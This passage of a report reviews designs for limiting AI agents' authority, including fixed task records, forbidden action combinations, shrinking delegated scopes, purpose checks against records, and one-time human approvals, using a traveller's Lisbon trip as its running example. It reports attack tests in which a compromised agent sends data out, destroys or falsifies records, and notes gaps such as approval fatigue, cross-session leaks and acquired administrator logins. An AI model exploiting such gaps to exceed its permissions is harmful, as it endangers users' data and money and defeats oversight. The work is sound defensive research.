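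*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) has similar limits. It tested task-specific scopes supplied by the researchers, using one small language model in 96 scheduled runs. Its results support the idea that a scope can block actions outside it, but in one task the model never reached the planted attack.

### A task record fixed in advance

In *Bounded Agents*, whoever starts a session declares the task in a record that the agent cannot edit. The record contains a sentence stating the objective, patterns for the resources and actions the task may involve, and a list of resources that are off limits regardless of anything else.

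The system also tracks what the agent has done. An agent with permission to read confidential documents and send external email could leak a document by doing one after the other. The system can prohibit that combination within a session, which ordinary scopes cannot do because a server checks each request separately.

To test this, *Bounded Agents* assumed that an attacker already controlled the model. In each of 609 pairings of a task with an attack, the test inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate call.

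| Type of attack | Succeeded without the system | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same kind of action as the user's own task. If the task involves writing calendar entries, a false entry looks like a legitimate one. Another benchmark included attacks that needed only one permitted action to do harm, and 60.4% of those succeeded.

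The protection also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed, by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval and by 8.6 points when a simulated user could approve those actions. These losses are much smaller than in Zhu and Wang's trials, but the two studies used different models and tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable.

The protection depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When *Bounded Agents* removed a single pair from the list, successful data theft on the second benchmark rose from zero to 39.9%. The list is harder to write for the Lisbon assistant, which has to both read private mail and write to hotels. The person who writes the record can make an exception for the task, but a broad exception would allow the data theft that the rule was meant to prevent. It would be safer to let the assistant write only to the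 hotel the traveller has chosen. An attacker might also have the agent read the mail in one session and send it in another, since the system keeps no history between sessions.

### Records the requester cannot write

El Helou and colleagues, Zhu and Wang, and *Bounded Agents* all take the declared task as given and derive limits from it. Das instead proposes checking whether the facts support the claimed purpose. In the draft's main example, a customer supplies a home address for an order. When the delivery service asks for the address, an enforcement point checks that the order exists, that the address belongs to that order, that the courier has been assigned and that the rules permit the operation. Other systems keep the records used in these checks, and the requester cannot alter them.

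An advertising system then tries to get the same address to estimate the household's income:

- It makes an honest request. The enforcement point refuses, because neither the caller nor the operation is on the permitted list.
- It labels the request "delivery" and cites the real order number. The enforcement point refuses again, because the caller's verified identity and the data's destination have not changed.
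- It runs inside secure hardware that can prove which program is running. The proof shows that the program is genuine, not that it has any right to the address.
- It tries to save only an income estimate, without the address. The system can refuse this too, if it has kept track of where the estimate came from.

The software that accompanies the draft refused all 2,000 requests that a test program had altered, including 500 with false purpose labels. Das wrote both the rules and the software, so the test confirms that the code works as designed but not that the design would suit a real company. Anyone who can change the order records can defeat the checks.

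Of the four designs, this one comes closest to testing a purpose, because a real delivery leaves traces that an advertiser cannot easily fake. It suits the start of the Lisbon trip less well, because only the traveller's own message shows that she is planning a trip. It is more useful later. For example, software could check that a hotel has a booking in her name before the assistant gives the hotel her passport number.

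### Delegated authority can only shrink

An assistant may pass parts of its task to other agents. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* uses the term attenuation for the practice of giving a delegate only part of the delegator's authority. *Bounded Agents* turns it into a rule. A scope S has four parts: the resources R that an agent may reach, the actions A that it may take, the classes of data D that it may handle and the combinations X that it must avoid. If an agent with scope S₁ delegates to an agent whose role allows S₂, the second agent receives

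S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A delegate may do only what both its own scope and the delegating agent's scope allow, and it inherits the prohibitions of both. Suppose the Lisbon assistant may read the calendar, read mail, search hotels and pay. It delegates to a hotel agent whose role allows it to read calendars, search hotels and cancel bookings. The hotel agent may then read the calendar and search hotels, but it cannot cancel bookings because the assistant was not allowed to.

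When several agents work on one task, they have to share a single limit on how much they spend or how many times they act. Wei and Xiong point out that if two agents are each allowed one purchase, they will buy two of whatever the user wanted. If the assistant has already spent 340 of the traveller's 900 euros, its delegates should have 560 left between them, not 560 each.

Under this rule, an assistant cannot pass on more authority than it has, but it could still pass on all of it. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained a model to choose narrower limits for its delegates. In one case, an agent had to decide whether a reported change to a land boundary was justified. It assigned the satellite images, the survey data and the legal text to separate agents, gave each only the tools and files it needed, and still completed the task. This single illustrative case suggests that narrow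 delegation need not prevent a task from succeeding.

Software also has to determine which of two permissions is narrower, and *Overlaying Governance* notes that the answer depends on the field. The traveller could let an agent see when she is free throughout the year, or let it read her full calendar entries for May. Neither permission contains the other, so somebody has to decide which one reveals less.

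Zhou and Zhang distinguish choosing a credential's scope from preserving it. Cryptography can stop a delegate from widening the scope, but a language model may have chosen the original one. If the model chose badly, every later agent can inherit the mistake.

An agent can also gain authority through something it obtains. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe a task that allows an agent to spend $20 on a cloud computer with read-only access. The price, payment and delivery are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credentials. They propose quarantining any resource an agent acquires until software has checked what that resource can do. On the Lisbon trip, the assistant might open an airline account that stores the traveller's card. Refunding the ticket would return her money but leave the assistant with a working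 login.

### Approval by a person

When software cannot tell whether an action fits the task, it can ask the user, and the approval should cover only that action. In the *Bounded Agents* design, an approval token works once, and only for an action with exactly the details the user saw. If the traveller approves a payment of 340 euros to an airline, the assistant cannot use her approval to pay 430 euros or to pay someone else.

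This prevents the assistant from changing the action after she has approved it, but it does not make her read the request. Zhu and Wang list approval fatigue as a threat, meaning the habit of approving requests unread. They also mention that an attacker could flood reviewers with plausible drafts. However, their trials involved no human reviewers, and *Bounded Agents* only simulated one. Wei and Xiong include the economics of approval prompts among the field's open problems. None of the four designs comes with measurements of how carefully people read such requests or how quickly their attention declines.

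The test results may make human review look more reliable than it would be in practice. Zhu and Wang's trials left 76 drafts for review, of which 40 were unsafe. A reviewer who found problems in about half the drafts would have good reason to keep reading them. Attacks are much rarer in everyday use. If one draft in a thousand were unsafe, the traveller would approve 999 harmless drafts for each one she should refuse, and she would find it hard not to approve drafts out of habit.

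### Which parts of a purpose software can enforce

All four designs replace the purpose with things that software can observe. Some parts of the traveller's request survive this translation better than others.

| Part of the purpose | Can software enforce it? | On the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Yes | The assistant may search and pay, but not delete mail |
| Resources | Yes, if somebody has chosen them well | It may open messages about Lisbon since March |
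| Amounts | Yes, if the system keeps a running total | It may spend 900 euros altogether |
| Time | Yes, for new requests | Its access ends after an hour |
| Reason | No, only indirect signs of it | It may open her sister's email to find a room or to help sell a loan |
| Downstream use | No, once the data leave the controlled system | The company may keep a copy of the email |

The condition about running totals matters in practice. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* reports an early trial in which an agent paid a legitimate bill twice. Both payments fell within the agent's scope because the scope specified the action and the resource but not the number of payments. A system can refuse the second payment only if it has a record of the first.

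Das's checks come closer to testing the reason for a request, because they exclude anyone without a suitable role in a real transaction. But a party with such a role can also want the data for a second reason, and every record will still support its request.

Das concedes that once the courier has properly received the address, the system that released it cannot stop him from copying it into another application. Zhu and Wang likewise do not treat a certificate as proof that later uses of the data will respect the purpose. An expiry time doesn't help either, since ending the assistant's access to a message doesn't erase what the company has already read.

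A designer can reduce the damage by releasing less data. The calendar service could give the assistant only the dates when the traveller is free, instead of her calendar entries. The company would then never learn about her medical appointment, so it could not misuse that information. This works less well for the sister's email, which some software has to read in full.

### What is in use and what is proposed

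OAuth and its scopes are widely used, including in agent software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, bases its authorization rules on OAuth. Zhou and Zhang report that MCP and A2A, a standard for communication between agents, provide only coarse scopes.

Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, which found that 40.55% offered tools without checking who was calling. Some of these servers may provide only public information. But the survey also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each authenticated callers.

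Some narrower controls already exist. Amazon's cloud service separates permission to start a computer from permission to attach a particular role to it, which addresses part of the problem of acquired authority. The AP2 payment protocol defines signed mandates that record what an agent may buy. Auth0, which sells login and access-control services, explains how developers can grant permissions separately for each task, specifying the agent, user, tools and lifetime, and delete them when the task ends. It also warns that things can go wrong when software translates the user's intent into permissions, the same step that caused problems in Zhu and Wang's trials.

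The four designs are still proposals. El Helou and colleagues work at Cisco, which has supported an open-source system that controls access tool by tool, a forerunner of their task-based method. Zhu and Wang's prototype keeps its certificates in temporary memory, and they say a production version would need persistent storage, among other things. *Bounded Agents* provides working code but no data from real deployments.

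Das's document is an internet draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is an individual submission that the IETF has not endorsed, and it will expire in March 2027 unless Das renews it. Das presents the design as a pattern for discussion rather than a new protocol, and reserves patent rights in it. Das expects the main burden of adoption to be organisational, because a company would first have to find out which of its records are reliable enough to check a request against.
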